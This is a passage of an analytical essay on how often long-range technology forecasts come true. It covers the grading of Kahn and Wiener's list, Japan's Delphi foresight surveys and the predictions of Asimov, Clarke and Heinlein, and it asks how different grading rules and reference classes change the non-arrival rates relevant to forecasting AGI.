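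Nuclear digging is near the very bottom of Albright's ranking, but both the United States and the Soviet Union had blown large craters with nuclear explosives before Kahn and Wiener published their list. The method worked, but people decided against using it widely, mostly for good reasons. If one working demonstration counts as arrival, nuclear digging had arrived before 1967. The labels "Oops" and "What?" don't distinguish a technology that can't be built from one that nobody wants.

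### Other graders and other denominators

Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's result. His own forecasts and those of his colleagues had been about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for himself. So Hines went through the hundred entries with what he calls his "tough grading hat" on. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close.

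Hines and Albright nearly agree on the total, but this is only partly reassuring. Hines knew Albright's answer before he started, and similar totals don't require agreement about individual forecasts. (Since 45 and 49 add up to less than 100, the two could in principle have passed entirely different forecasts, though they surely didn't.) The 25% of forecasts that were close are more informative. Counting them as misses gives a miss rate of 51%, and counting them as hits gives 26%, so the same grader's treatment of near misses can about double the miss rate for the same list.

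Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, got a lower figure for *The Year 2000*, with 12 successes in 32 forecasts, or 37.5%. Her study, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, covers long-range forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The 32 are the forecasts from the book whose outcomes her team could verify, so they are a different sample from Albright's hundred. Across all the documents in the study, the team verified only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, because it lacked the time or the information for the others. If it is easier to document that something exists than that it doesn't, leaving out the unverified forecasts would raise the success rate.

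Mullins also defines success differently. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 and aimed at 2000, the window is roughly 1990 to 2010. This is more forgiving than Albright's deadline if a technology came late, but a technology that arrived in 1985 would count as a failure because it came too soon.

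Her tables show how much this matters over the whole study. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 152 were successes and 271 were failures. But the events in 236 of the 423 had happened at some point, so 84 of the failures, or 31%, were forecasts of things that did happen, outside the window. Quoting the 64% failure rate as a non-arrival rate would overstate non-arrival by 20 percentage points, even before counting events that might happen later.

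Mullins's team applied the same rules throughout and found that 68% of the forecasts in a NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, succeeded, compared with 16% of those in a 1964 RAND study by Gordon and Helmer. Both documents are lists fixed in advance, so someone looking for a base rate could reasonably choose either. The gap between them is larger than the gap that different graders seem to have produced for Kahn and Wiener's list.

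Even the forecasts that the team could verify often needed interpretation. For *The Year 2000*, Mullins reports that 40% needed a moderate amount or a lot. Gordon and Helmer, for example, predicted that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, but the bazooka had been around since 1942. In cases like this, the team assumed it had probably misunderstood the forecast.

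### Three entries under two readings

Three entries from Kahn and Wiener's hundred illustrate how much a reading can change.

Entry 66, "new techniques for keeping physically fit or acquiring physical skills", is one of the entries on which Albright's judges agreed least. On a lenient reading, any method of exercise that people hadn't used in 1967 counts, so aerobics classes fulfilled the forecast within a few years. A strict reading applies Kahn and Wiener's own rule that each item must bring a significant change rather than a minor improvement. A new sort of gym class doesn't meet that standard, so on this reading the forecast missed.

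Entry 75 is "shared-time" computers, public and interconnected, that homes and businesses can use on a metered basis. In 1967 time-sharing meant that many people used one large machine through terminals. Shortly before 2000, the economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that the forecasters had expected terminals to a central computer and had missed the personal computer. This is a little unfair, since entry 84 is a home computer that communicates with the outside world. Entry 75 was wrong if it meant terminals to a central machine, but dial-up internet access had fulfilled it by 2000 if it meant that households could reach a public network of computers and pay by the minute. This is an example of definition drift, in which the words stay the same but the technology people associate with them changes.

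Entry 54 is automated grocery and department stores. Kay says these are technically feasible, "but we don't want them". The entry came true if one working store is enough, but not if such stores had to be in common use. Kay's explanation is about demand in the 1990s, and demand can change. Many supermarkets now have customers scan their own shopping, and a grader has to decide whether that makes them automated stores or just stores with fewer cashiers.

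All three arrived on the lenient reading and none did on the strict one. Three entries on a list of a hundred change the rate by only three percentage points. But if twenty entries are this loosely worded, which is plausible since 21 begin with "new", two careful graders could differ by twenty points while agreeing on all the facts.

### Whether AGI belongs with the computers

Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. The summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* from Bell Labs lists them, including defense, materials, aerospace, and computers and communication. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other fields.

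For anyone using the list as a reference class for AGI, the choice of which forecasts to include matters more than any dispute about grading. About 55% of all the forecasts missed, compared with about 20% of those on computers and communication. Restricting the class to that group lowers the odds of a miss from 55:45 to 20:80, a factor of almost five. In the odds formula from the first section, a compiler who was five times as likely to include a hit as a miss would produce about the same change.

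The simplest argument for putting AGI in the computing class is that AGI would be a computer program. Albright's explanation of the 80% provides a better argument. He argues that in 1967 the underlying technologies were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper, and that the continuation of this trend made long-range forecasts possible. Falling costs let more people learn and contribute, which pushed costs down further. AI also runs on hardware that has been getting cheaper for decades, so the same reasoning might apply to it.

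Entry 76 on the list is the widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional assistance, with examples ranging from translation and medical diagnosis to computers acting, "to some degree", as a "general intellectual collaborator". In 2000 the easier examples had arrived, but the last one hadn't. People now use language models for nearly everything in the entry. On a strict reading, the forecast missed its deadline and came true later, which is some evidence against assuming that late computing forecasts will never come true.

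A skeptic could object that the subclass was picked after the grades were in, and that one of nine fields will come out best even if only by chance. Suppose each field had eleven entries and every entry had an independent 45% chance of success. At least one field would then reach nine out of eleven about one time in eight. Luck is therefore possible but not the most likely explanation, and it is less likely still if computing was one of the larger fields. Kay's essay is further evidence against luck. He went through the list several years before Albright published and also found that the forecasters had got a lot right in electronics and very little outside it.

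A better objection is that the computing forecasts that did well were mostly about more and cheaper versions of things that already existed. Businesses had computers in 1967, and communication satellites were in orbit. Forecasting that both would spread is quite different from forecasting AGI, which nobody had built or knew how to build. The dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed are also computing forecasts, and all 15 that had come due by 2012 had failed. So a computing forecast from that period could belong either to a class with an 80% success rate or to one with a success rate of zero.

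Some evidence also suggests that other features of a forecast matter more than its field. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did better, as did shorter-range ones. This fits Albright's explanation fairly well. If he is right, the computing forecasts benefited from a steady trend that someone could have measured in 1967, and a forecast about batteries or crops should have done about as well if it had an equally steady trend behind it.

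It follows that AGI belongs with Albright's computing forecasts to the extent that continuing the trends in computing is enough to produce it. This rule is hard to apply because, although the trends are well measured, most of the argument about AGI is over whether they are enough. Someone who assigns AGI to the 80% class is already assuming that they are.

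## Japan's technology surveys and the category "partially realized"

Kahn and Wiener's list was the work of two people and had a single deadline. In Japan, panels of experts have drawn up much longer lists of future technologies about every five years since 1971, and later panels have graded the earlier lists. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, writes that no other country has an unbroken series of this kind. The first survey had 644 topics, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

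The topics in Japan's surveys, like the items on Kahn and Wiener's list, were chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. The grades are harder to use, because more than half of them are neither yes nor no.

### How the surveys work

A topic is a short description of a future technology or social system, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over the surveys starting with the fifth. Its report *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) describes how panels wrote the topics. Twelve panels, with 135 members in total, chose keywords for the most important issues, grouped the keywords into areas, and wrote 832 topics across those areas. The organizers then asked a much larger group of experts how important each topic was and when it would arrive, looking about thirty years ahead.

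Japan's technology surveys use the Delphi method, as did the 1964 RAND study that did so badly in Mullins's comparison. Experts fill in a questionnaire, and the organizers send them the same questions again with a summary of everyone's answers. Some respondents move toward the majority, so the answers converge, and the median becomes the forecast. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, checked this on the tenth survey and found that repeating the questions brought opinions together, especially on dates, and moved the date later for around a fifth of the topics.

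Experts can converge on the wrong answer. Respondents to the sixth survey expected people to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Yokoo considers this a typical weakness of the method, because a median doesn't show the minority who predicted the breakthrough.

Inaccurate dates matter less for a non-arrival rate than one might expect. The graders in 2009 checked only whether a technology had arrived, because they often couldn't say exactly when. So a technology that came ten years later than forecast counts as an arrival here, but would be a miss in Keenable's archive.

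### What "partially realized" covers

In 2009, panels graded the topics in the first five surveys as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". Yokoo explains that "partially realized" includes topics where only some of the contents had been realized and topics that had been realized from some viewpoints but not all. When a panel chose "not realized", it discussed why.

A later grading that NISTEP commissioned from the Institute for Future Engineering (IFENG), *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), is more explicit. It divides partially realized topics into those with several parts, some of which exist; those with an unclear definition that have come true to some degree; and those that have come true in part but not completely. More research might complete a topic that asks for a test and a cure when only the test exists, but it can't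 complete a vague topic, because nobody knows what completing it would involve.

Graders assessed each of the first five surveys about twenty years after it took place. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results. The last column, added here, is the sum of the partial and unrealized shares.

| Survey | Year of grading | Realized | Partially realized | Not realized (lenient non-arrival) | Partially or not realized (strict non-arrival) |
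|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 72% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 79% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 80% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 84% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 90% |

Across the five surveys, non-arrival rates range from 16% to 36% under lenient grading and from 72% to 90% under strict grading. The averages, weighted by each survey's number of topics, are about 29% and 82%. Switching from lenient to strict grading therefore multiplies the odds of non-arrival by about eleven. By comparison, moving AGI from Albright's whole list to his computing forecasts, as in the last section, changed the odds by a factor of five.

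The two grading rules rank the surveys differently. The first survey has the worst record of the five under lenient grading and the best under strict grading, so whether forecasters in 1971 did better than forecasters in 1992 depends on the rule.

The share of topics in the "realized" column fell from 28% to 10% partly because the mix of topics changed. IFENG sorted the topics by how soon respondents expected them. Short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey and 32% of the second, but under 2% of the fifth. The graders allowed every survey roughly twenty years, so a survey with hardly any short-term topics was bound to have fewer realized by then. The fall alone therefore isn't enough to show that technology has slowed down or that Japanese experts have become worse at forecasting.

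### Why widespread use is hard to grade

Most topics specify a stage, predicting that people will understand something, develop it, put it to practical use, or use it widely. IFENG notes that topics about widespread use depend on social conditions as well as technology, that graders find them difficult, and that many are classed as "partially realized".

One working device is enough to settle a topic about development. But one 1987 topic was that a system for exchanging second-hand goods would come "into widespread use at the nation-wide level", with no number of users specified. The grade is obvious if almost nobody or almost everybody uses the system, but most technologies spend years or decades in between, and a careful grader will then choose the middle grade. A technology can also spread through hospitals and never reach homes, and "from some viewpoints, but not from all" is a fair description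 of that.

Still, topics about widespread use can't be the whole explanation. They made up 27% of the fifth survey, and 58% of that survey's topics got the middle grade. Even if all the topics about widespread use got that grade, the other 31 percentage points would have to come from topics about understanding, development or practical use, where the standard for arrival should be clearer. Vague wording and topics with several parts probably explain much of the rest.

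Counting partially realized topics as realized can also make forecasts look too cautious. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years earlier than expected, all of them graded "partially realized". They include gene therapy for many genetic diseases, tourism around the Earth by spaceship, and balancing the Earth's heat budget through clean energy and other efforts. It's hard to see which part of the last topic had happened by 2009. If only fully realized topics counted, none of the 13 would have arrived early.

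### Does waiting help the other 30%?

Yokoo reports that the share of topics fully realized rises over time, but that about 30% stay unrealized. She infers that these topics can't be realized within a few decades, or that they have become obsolete or meaningless.

If she's right, this is the flat stretch that medical statisticians look for in a survival curve, and the share of predicted technologies that never arrive might be not far below 30%. (Her own wording is weaker than that, since something that takes longer than "tens of years" can still arrive.)

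The published share of unrealized topics does look flat over time. By the weighted average above, 29% of the topics in the five surveys were unrealized after about twenty years. In 2009, when the first survey was 38 years old, the figure for all five was still around 30%. IFENG's 2022 report describes the same 2009 grading as about two-thirds realized, which would leave about 33% unrealized.

But the totals may have changed too little. The fifth survey had its twenty-year grading in 2009, but by then the technologies in the other four had had between 5 and 20 more years to arrive. The unrealized share for those four was about 28% at the twenty-year gradings and between 29% and 34% in 2009, depending on which total one uses. The figures are rounded, so the rise may not be real. But some technologies must have arrived in those years, so with fixed definitions and standards the unrealized share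 should have fallen. The most likely explanation is that the graders changed. A new panel that is slightly stricter can regrade some "partially realized" technologies as "not realized" and offset the new arrivals.

Repeated topics are another problem. Yokoo notes that most of the topics that failed were in more than one survey. For example, a way to stop cancer from spreading around the body appears once in the second survey and then twice in each of the next three, under both medicine and life science, while the forecast date moves from 1993 to 2007 or 2011. That makes seven unrealized entries for one missing treatment, and the ninth survey included it again. The first section showed that counting by prediction gives extra weight to whatever is late. That happens here because the panels drop a technology that works, or replace it with something more ambitious, but ask about one that doesn't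 work again every five years.

The best test would be to follow the unrealized topics themselves. Yokoo gives 13 examples of important topics from the fifth survey that respondents had expected by 2009 and that graders then marked "not realized". At least two have been realized since. One is long-distance optical communication by coherent methods, which read the phase of the light as well as its brightness and are now standard on long fiber links. The other is a mass storage device that writes more than a gigabyte per second, as ordinary solid-state drives in laptops now do. The panels had attributed both failures to technical difficulty. Others on the list, such as an HIV vaccine and the wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, have still not been realized. Yokoo chose the 13 topics as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many unrealized topics arrived later, but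 they do show that some of the 30% were only late.

IFENG's reassessment nearly settles the matter. It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that had appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked "not realized". Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally took the results to specialists in each field. About 70% of the topics were classified as realized or partially realized.

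This matches the earlier 70%, but most of the technologies are different. Nine-tenths of the topics had not been graded before and were 20 to 25 years old. Finding 30% unrealized at about that age is equally consistent with some technologies never being realized and with many taking thirty or forty years.

We also can't tell from the total what happened to the 147, for which IFENG's report gives no separate result. If about 30% of the 1,596 topics were unrealized, that's roughly 480, which could include all of the 147 or none of them. The unrealized share of the other topics would be about 23% if all 147 were unrealized and about 33% if all 147 were realized, and both figures are plausible.

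The 147 also aren't a representative sample of the fifth survey's topics still unrealized in 2009. There were about 370 of those (32% of 1,149), and most of the other 220 or so had presumably reappeared in the sixth or seventh survey, where IFENG counted them. The 147 are the ones that later panels didn't think worth asking about again, and they probably had poorer prospects than the topics the panels kept.

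### Technologies that lost to another technology

The panels gave five kinds of reasons for marking topics "not realized": technical problems, social problems, cost, too little need, and the arrival of an alternative technology. Technical problems are the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health they account for more than 75% of the unrealized topics. Cost matters more in energy, transport, construction and space. In the first two surveys, which included many social topics, social problems and lack of need came up fairly often.

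Alternative technologies appear most often in communications and electronics. Yokoo puts their share at around 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, but the figure comes from a passage on communications and may apply only to that field.

The clearest case is ISDN, a standard for carrying voice and data digitally over telephone lines. Respondents to the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network covering almost every country by 2004, with automatic connection from Japan. In 2009 the panel marked the topic "not realized" and gave an alternative technology as the reason, since by then people were connecting to other countries through the Internet.

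The third survey, ten years earlier, included a topic about an international *data communication* network that would cover almost every country and connect directly with Japan's own network. Yokoo lists it among her examples of realized topics. The two topics describe nearly the same thing, but the later one was a miss because it named a particular technology. The 1992 panel probably thought it was being more precise. Anyone who counts realized topics in these surveys will find one hit and one miss for a single development, and may conclude that forecasts of international networks succeed half the time.

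Other cases look similar. The fourth survey included a forecast that optical memory cards would be widely used for digital books, and the fifth included a forecast of car navigation with a fiber-optic gyroscope. People have digital books and car navigation, but not by those methods. The panels' labels don't always identify such cases. For example, the panels applied the label "low needs" to the fourth survey's electronic newspapers, which were supposed to reach subscribers through scrambled satellite or terrestrial broadcasts. People did want to read newspapers on a screen, but they use the Internet for it.

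Lack of need can also be temporary. Another topic with that label is programming by voice input, which the second survey expected by 1996. People can now describe a program aloud to a language model and have it write the code. The 1977 panel probably didn't have this in mind, but a grader today would at least hesitate to give the topic the same label.

When another technology replaces a predicted one, people can get what they wanted even though the predicted method has not arrived. If the 30% figure does apply to all unrealized topics, and each replacement counts as an arrival, the unrealized shares of the fourth and fifth surveys fall from 29% and 32% to about 20% and 22%. That correction would be right for someone asking whether machines will ever do most of the thinking that people do, but wrong for someone asking whether a particular design will ever work.

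Some replacements were certain from the start. Yokoo mentions that panels sometimes listed incompatible technologies as alternative futures. If only one of two designs can be adopted for the same purpose, at least one of the topics will go unrealized, however well the experts understood the field. A list with many such pairs can have a high non-arrival rate even if some technology ends up serving every purpose on it.

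### Topics that changed between surveys

Solar cells were in the surveys from the beginning, but the target changed between surveys, so the technology could meet one target and still fall short of another. The first survey specified a solar cell material that converts more than 20% of light into electricity, which Yokoo marks as realized. The second specified the same efficiency at a thousandth of the price or less. The third specified 8% efficiency from amorphous silicon, a form of silicon without a regular crystal structure, and this was also realized. The fourth and fifth specified large amorphous silicon cells with more than 20% efficiency, which respondents expected in 1998 and 2004 respectively.

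That version stayed on the list through the eighth survey in 2005, and the panels in 2009 marked it "not realized". The ninth survey lists low-cost, large-area, thin-film cells with at least 20% efficiency and, as Yokoo points out, no longer names the material. If thin-film cells made of something else meet the new target, the reworded topic will have come true even though the old version remains unrealized. Ordinary crystalline silicon solar panels have passed 20% and are on roofs all over the world, but they satisfy neither wording because they aren't thin-film.

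The panels caused this definition drift by rewording the topic, whereas the words in Kahn and Wiener's list stayed the same while readers came to picture something else. Each change was sensible, because a survey for 2010 had little reason to ask about a material that engineers were giving up on. But a grader who follows the topic through the series has to decide whether it is one technology or several.

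Such rewriting was common enough that IFENG's reassessment has a category for it, "revised topics", defined as those for which the seventh survey set a higher target than the sixth or moved on to a later stage, for instance from development to practical use. Each of these seems to count once among the 1,596, in its later and harder form. Suppose the sixth survey asked for a battery that lasts 10 hours, engineers built one, and the seventh asked for 20. If no battery lasts 20 hours yet, the count includes the unmet 20-hour target but not the 10-hour target that was met. The unrealized share therefore tends to be too high for any technology that advanced quickly enough for panels to raise the target.

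A topic's target can also change to a different one between surveys. A road traffic control system has been a topic since the first survey, and its predicted date kept moving later. Up to the seventh survey, the panels wanted to measure traffic and control its flow. In the eighth they wanted to manage demand for road space, and by the ninth the subject had split into separate topics, including automatic driving and working at home. "Still not realized" is true of all of these, but by the ninth survey it no longer refers to the system people imagined in 1971.

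### The topics that name AI

Yokoo lists 13 topics as early arrivals, including artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain. Respondents in 1992 expected it in 2017. The panel marked it "partially realized" in 2009, eight years early.

Yokoo's article doesn't say what the panel had seen. In 2009 computers could beat chess champions and recognize speech moderately well, and neural networks, which borrow some ideas from the brain, had been around for decades. Perhaps that was enough for some of the contents of the topic, or for some viewpoints. Under a lenient rule, though not a strict one, AI of this kind had arrived before anyone invented the systems that people now argue about calling AGI. Like the ISDN topic, this one also specifies a method, so a machine could reason better than any human and still not qualify if it reasoned in a way that brains don't.

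Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in science and technology forecasts from a Delphi survey search on generative AI and artificial intelligence*, searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 122, none of them in the first three surveys and the rest spread very unevenly:

| Survey | Year | Topics naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1987 | 13 |
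| Fifth | 1992 | 14 |
| Sixth | 1997 | 10 |
| Seventh | 2001 | 5 |
| Eighth | 2005 | 1 |
| Ninth | 2010 | 0 |
| Tenth | 2015 | 6 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 29 |
| Twelfth | 2025 | 44 |

The share of topics naming AI also fell and then rose, so the length of the surveys doesn't explain the change. The fifth survey had 1,149 topics, and about 1.2% of them named AI. The eighth had 858, according to NISTEP's report on it, and one named AI. The twelfth has about 836, according to NISTEP's call for respondents (2024), and 44 of them, a little over 5%, name AI.

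Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the numbers to booms in AI. Panels choose topics a few years before a survey comes out, so the fourth survey's topics date from the early 1980s, when the second AI boom was starting. The increase from the tenth survey onwards matches the third boom, which Kishimoto and Tomizawa date from 2010. Between the booms, the panels nearly stopped mentioning AI. The ninth survey, which has no topics mentioning AI, came out in 2010, about two years before neural networks began to beat older methods at recognizing images.

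Some of the swing may come from changes in vocabulary. A keyword search finds topics that name AI, but people describe similar work as pattern recognition or intelligent systems when the name is out of fashion, and attach the name to farm management and building inspection when it's in fashion. There were also good reasons to ask more about AI in 2025 than in 2010, since AI could do more. But salience surely plays a part, and it can now affect the choice of topics through press releases, which researchers put out about subjects that are attracting attention. For the eleventh survey, Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists press releases among the material behind the choice, along with earlier survey topics and the minutes of government councils, and NISTEP says that software collected press releases from universities and other research institutions.

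The AI topics changed in content as well as number. During the earlier boom, panels asked about a "hybrid" artificial intelligence that joined computer chips to living cells in four consecutive surveys, and about a chip that understands emotions in three. The recent topics are mostly practical, such as AI for diagnosis, drug discovery and stopping the spread of false information, but a few are far more ambitious. The twelfth survey includes one topic on general-purpose AI at or above the level of human specialists and another on measures for dealing with a singularity in which AI surpasses people.

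So an "AI" subclass of this reference class, seemingly the natural one for AGI, would rest on very little data. Grading has reached only the seventh survey, so only 42 AI topics are old enough to have been graded. All of them come from one boom, and several are repeats. Another 79, about two-thirds of the total, come from the last three surveys. If NISTEP keeps to its twenty-year interval, the general-purpose AI topic in the twelfth survey will first be graded around 2045.

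## The predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Japan's panels wrote their topics before anyone knew the outcomes, but fashion affected what they asked about. A compiler can also keep hindsight out of a list by choosing people instead of predictions. The compiler picks a few writers for a reason unrelated to their accuracy, collects everything they said about the future, and grades all of it.

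Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and had warned against looking only at those who became famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably been reasonably thoughtful about it. He vaguely remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three", looked up the phrase, and chose the three writers he found, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

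He first searched briefly for the writers' predictions to see whether they were relevant, and found a couple of articles with a few good and bad examples. He says he didn't check anyone else's predictions and then discard the results, which would have biased the selection.

### What Arb counted

Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to grade the three writers' predictions. Arb gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and left out all their fiction. It then searched the files for predictions, dropped those unrelated to technology, and had contractors help grade the rest as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The graders also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their feedback.

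Most of the predictions had no clear date. The diary experiments suggested that people tend to forget an undated prediction unless it comes true. Arb kept these predictions and generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. An undated prediction could therefore be counted as a failure, although its deadline was a guess. Karnofsky's figures cover resolved predictions with time horizons of at least thirty years, and the thirty-year minimum excludes very few of the resolved predictions.

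The last column of the table, added here, counts everything ambiguous as wrong.

| Writer and group | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
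| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

"Technology only" means predictions about what technology would be able to do, not its effects on the economy or culture. Together, the three writers made 110 right, 106 wrong and 43 ambiguous predictions of this kind. The miss rate is 49% without the ambiguous predictions, 41% if they count as hits and 58% if they count as misses. About three-quarters of these predictions are Clarke's, so the totals mostly reflect his record.

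Karnofsky thinks the three writers' record looks fine, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is most impressed by Asimov. Of Asimov's difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, five were right, one was wrong, and four were ambiguous or near misses. Excluding those four, he was right 83% of the time, but with only six predictions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong.

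The difficulty ratings are somewhat unreliable because the graders had to guess how far a prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, and they already knew how it had turned out. Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact each other anywhere on Earth was in the strictest group until Arb lowered its difficulty to 3. Karnofsky disagreed with the change, but communications satellites were already in orbit in 1964, which supports the lower rating.

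### Correct predictions of things that never came

The 49% miss rate differs from the rate at which technologies failed to arrive, because some of the correct predictions were about technologies that did not arrive. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, which is a hit partly because no crewed ship had. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel and that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, though the cure itself would be a miss on a list of predicted technologies.

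Some of the wrong predictions were only early. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Two American landers were there by then, and several rovers have explored the planet since, though arguably not "all over" it. His 1960 prediction that huge factories would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century, is a much better candidate for non-arrival. Calculating a non-arrival rate from Arb's list would require checking whether each predicted technology exists, rather than whether the writer was right.

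### Are classic writers survivors?

Karnofsky's selection rule assumes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein became famous because their fiction entertained people at the time. But their status as the "Big Three" also reflects the judgment of readers over the following decades. If the future a writer imagined starts to look silly, people may stop reading him, and he may never become a classic. The writers who are still famous would then be better at predicting than the forgotten ones, whom Karnofsky had no reason to look up.

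Heinlein is some evidence against this, since he predicted badly and became a classic author anyway. Clarke is a harder case, because he is famous for a correct prediction as well as for his novels. In 1945 he proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above one spot on Earth.

How much this matters depends on why such writers had been right. If they were lucky, their other predictions should be no better than anyone else's, and grading many of their nonfiction predictions mostly removes the problem. If they were skilled, their nonfiction predictions would be better too, so Arb's figures would be a fair estimate for skilled amateurs but too favorable for the average amateur. That is more like choosing a narrower reference class than choosing predictions because they came true.

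The missing two-thirds of the nonfiction could be a bigger problem. Arb used what it could get in digital form, and an old article may be more likely to be online if an editor later republished it for its foresight. Across all three writers, 218 predictions were wrong and 171 right, a miss rate of 56%. If wrong predictions were half as likely as right ones to be in the files Arb found, *r* is 1/2 and the true miss rate is 72%. There's no particular evidence for one half, but the sample of predictions could be biased even if the writers were chosen fairly.

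### Luu's stricter rules

The programmer Dan Luu found a far worse record, though mostly for people other than these three. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which also does not appear to be selected for accuracy. By his count, Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For several others, Luu found either no correct predictions or too few clear ones to score. He gives no percentages for Asimov, Clarke or Heinlein.

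The contrast with Arb comes partly from the people Luu graded, who were known for predicting the future and not for novels, and partly from his rules. He grades predictions as written and counts a near miss as a miss. He won't grade a statement that something "may" happen, because it is true whether or not the thing happens. He also often declines to grade predictions that an existing trend will continue or become more important.

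Rules like these can greatly change a rate. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86%, citing a Wikipedia list of predictions, and Luu's 7% comes from the same list. Even when the grades are fixed, the rate depends on how they are summarized. Volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 from 1 for true to 5 for false, and adding up all their votes gives 12% true. Luu objected that this total means little because the volunteers had skipped predictions as they pleased. He averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 (3%) round to "true". A reply, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, counts 6 predictions with a median grade of 1, 8 with an average below 2, and 14 (13%) whose most common grade is 1.

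Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of his percentages instead of counting them as wrong. Arb put near misses in the same category as ambiguous predictions, which Luu would leave out. If Luu accepted all of Arb's other grades, his figures would be between the last two columns of the table: 35% to 44% for Asimov over all predictions, 40% to 47% for Clarke and 28% to 32% for Heinlein. Luu agrees that this change alone would leave the three writers well ahead of the futurists he evaluated.

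Luu also objects to some of the predictions that Arb graded "unambiguously right". One is a passage of questions about computers in professional sports, including whether the public would lose interest "if matters became more predictable" and whether people would enjoy beating the computer. Luu doesn't think these questions amount to a prediction, and nothing in the passage would be false if none of it happened. Arb's grade makes sense if the passage implies that teams will use computers, which they do. But a grader who thought the writer expected the public to lose interest could just as well mark it wrong.

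In another passage, the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb also graded this as correct, while Luu would exclude it because of the "may well". Removing those words makes the prediction worse, because it's hard to imagine what using this ability to its fullest would look like, and the literal claim is probably false. The prediction is correct only if it means something like "people will do creative work with computers", which is a reasonable guess at the meaning but is a prediction supplied by the grader.

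In both cases, Arb asked whether the writer had roughly the right picture, while Luu asked whether the sentence could have turned out false. Luu's question is better for measuring a hit rate, but his examples don't show that the three writers predicted as badly as Kurzweil. If every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong, Luu would have to count about 73% of Arb's 171 hits as misses, or exclude about 81% of them, to bring the combined hit rate for all predictions down to 10%. He says that "many" of the hits are doubtful, but he probably doesn't mean such a large share.

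*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* objects to counting every prediction that isn't fully true as false. A 1960 prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is technically wrong, but not in the same way as a 1960 prediction for 1965 that still hasn't come true. The objection is right when measuring the share of predicted technologies that haven't arrived, because the technology that arrived in 2011 exists.

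### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Graders sensibly leave out predictions that are too vague to check, so the success rate they report covers only the precise ones. If precise predictions come true more or less often than vague ones, that rate is wrong for the vague ones.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives examples of both precise and vague forecasts. The precise ones include a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon by the same year. One vague example is a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If beating people at chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

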